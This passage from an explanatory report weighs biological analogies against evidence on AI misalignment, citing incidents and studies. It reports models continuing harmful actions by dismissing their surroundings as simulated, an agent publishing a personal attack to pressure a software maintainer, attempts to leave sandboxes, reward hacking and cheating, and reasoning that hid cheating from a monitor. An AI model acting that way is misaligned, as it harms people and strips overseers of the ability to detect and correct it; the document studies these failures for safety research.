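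It did find recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model admitted that it might do more harm but mostly kept going, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same computer output without the preceding work were much more likely to recognize it as real.

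People also make excuses for ignoring a warning when they have nearly finished something, so the model could have picked up the habit from human writing. Or reinforcement learning could have favoured such excuses, because a model that abandons a task usually earns no reward. Anthropic checked for this second cause and found biased reasoning in records of its training runs, but the bias did not increase as the runs went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

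These incidents show that a model can learn a set of principles, follow them in most conversations, and disregard them many hours into a difficult task. The models also received a great deal of other training and might have behaved worse without the constitution, so the incidents don't show that it had no effect.

Anthropic (2026) also describes a case that looks more like spite. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to change his mind. Human writing contains many examples of such behaviour, so the case fits Bengio and colleagues' warning that imitation passes on unpleasant human drives as well as kind ones. But the agent may have attacked him only because pressure seemed a useful way to get its code accepted, and one incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

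### More capable models

If the pessimistic argument is right, misbehaviour should get worse as models become more capable. After the incidents, Anthropic tested eight of its models in simulations. In one, the models were given a hacking exercise that they could solve only by going outside its stated limits. In another, they were given ordinary software tasks that they could complete only by testing or breaking the boundaries of their sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. The table lists the models roughly from oldest to newest.

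| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Taken alone, the hacking exercise results up to Mythos 5 fit the pessimistic prediction. The rate then fell by more than half with Mythos 5.1, even though Anthropic describes it as the most capable of these models. With 150 runs per model, chance could easily explain the difference between 31% and 33%, but not the fall from 82%. Attempts to leave the sandbox mostly declined from Opus 4.6 onwards, again with Mythos 5 as an exception.

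Anthropic suspects that reward hacking explains most of the differences between models, and that the newer ones benefited when the company removed faulty training environments. Results from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack support this. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight models in the table did.

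These rates are weak evidence of how often the models would cause harm in normal use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke them. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they concluded, correctly, that some or all of their surroundings were fake. They may have reached that conclusion through biased reasoning or because the simulation was unconvincing.

There has been no steady rise with ability, but this doesn't rule out Soares's sharp left turn, which concerns a sudden jump to options that training never covered. The newer models improved while their developers watched them, compared versions and changed the training, much as Christiano's breeders would. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, confirmed that the company had paused training on the models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

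### How well further training works

A study from August 2026 gives the best evidence that training can correct known faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of repairing other models. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. For each one, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods for a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

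share closed = (new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

A model that rose from 40% to 91% on a test of honesty would have gained 51 of the 60 missing points, or 85%. To discourage narrow fixes, the researchers combined several tests for each fault so that the overall score fell to zero if the result on any one test did not improve.

The best method for each of the ten faults also improved results on a test that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers, but the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. When the automated researchers trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. CoinRun agents that had seen the coin in only one place had the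 same problem.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. An earlier study, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also found that an automated agent could reduce flattery, political bias and some responses to harmful requests.

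These results favour Belrose's view that changing a network from the inside is a powerful method, and they are also consistent with the breeding analogy. But all of the repairs addressed faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Their automated researchers also tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

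Developers can't train away a fault they haven't noticed, and they have missed several serious ones. Anthropic's tests before release didn't reveal how reckless Mythos 5 could be, because none of them combined mixed signs of whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic later ran the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for sabotage or recklessness. The monitor treated the claim that everything was simulated as true and didn't flag the incident. The model that Qi and colleagues had trained to cheat also looked normal in standard evaluations.

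Training can make a fault harder to see. Golechha and colleagues found that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model led some models to cheat while stating in their written reasoning that they were solving the problem honestly. Christiano worried about an AI that would deliberately act friendly to pass its tests. The deception in these models could happen without such a plan, because training changed what they did without making their written reasoning reflect it.

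### Where the predictions agree and where they fail

Several of the results fit more than one of the comparisons. Natural selection and human learning both suggest that a system will pursue something that merely accompanied reward, and breeding and human learning both suggest that further training will help. The comparisons differ more clearly on whether a system adopts the training objective itself, whether small changes have only small effects, and whether more capable systems misbehave more.

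| Prediction | Comparison behind it | Evidence so far | How it has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems will pursue things that only accompanied reward in training | Natural selection and human learning | Agents ran right instead of to the coin, and collected keys they didn't need | Right in simple games, but doesn't separate the two |
| Systems won't take up the training objective when they learn what it is | Natural selection | Some models trained to cheat pursued high scores and tampered with their reward | Wrong for these models |
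| Ordinary training won't make systems that mainly want reward | Human learning, in Turner's version | Models sought reward after training on faulty tasks, but only where they had a grader | Partly wrong |
| Misbehaviour will grow with ability | Natural selection | Severe harm in one simulation rose to 82% of runs, then fell to about a third in newer models | No steady rise, and no test yet of a sudden jump |
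| Systems will go wrong mainly where nobody checked | Breeding | Tests before release missed the recklessness of Mythos 5 | Right |
| Agents scored one at a time will harm one another | Breeding, from the hens | Agents took risks to help one another and attacked an outside company | Wrong in the best-known case |
| Old habits will return despite continued reward | Animal training | Some models forgot how to cheat, then relearned it | No clear case yet |
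| A small change in training will make a small change in values | Human learning | Training on insecure code changed answers about unrelated subjects | Wrong for some language models |
| Further training will correct departures | Breeding and human learning | Automated repairs reduced ten known faults | Right for faults that developers can measure, with long-term results unknown |
| Failures will be rare and mild | Innate reward system, in Noosphere89's version | Agents broke into real organizations' systems | Wrong about mildness |
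| More reinforcement learning will make models more ruthless | Innate reward system, in Byrnes's version | Rewarding cheats produced reckless attacks, but newer models behaved better after changes to their training | Depends on what developers reward |
| Narrow training will change a model's whole personality | None | It did in several experiments, though rates varied widely | Nobody predicted it from biology |
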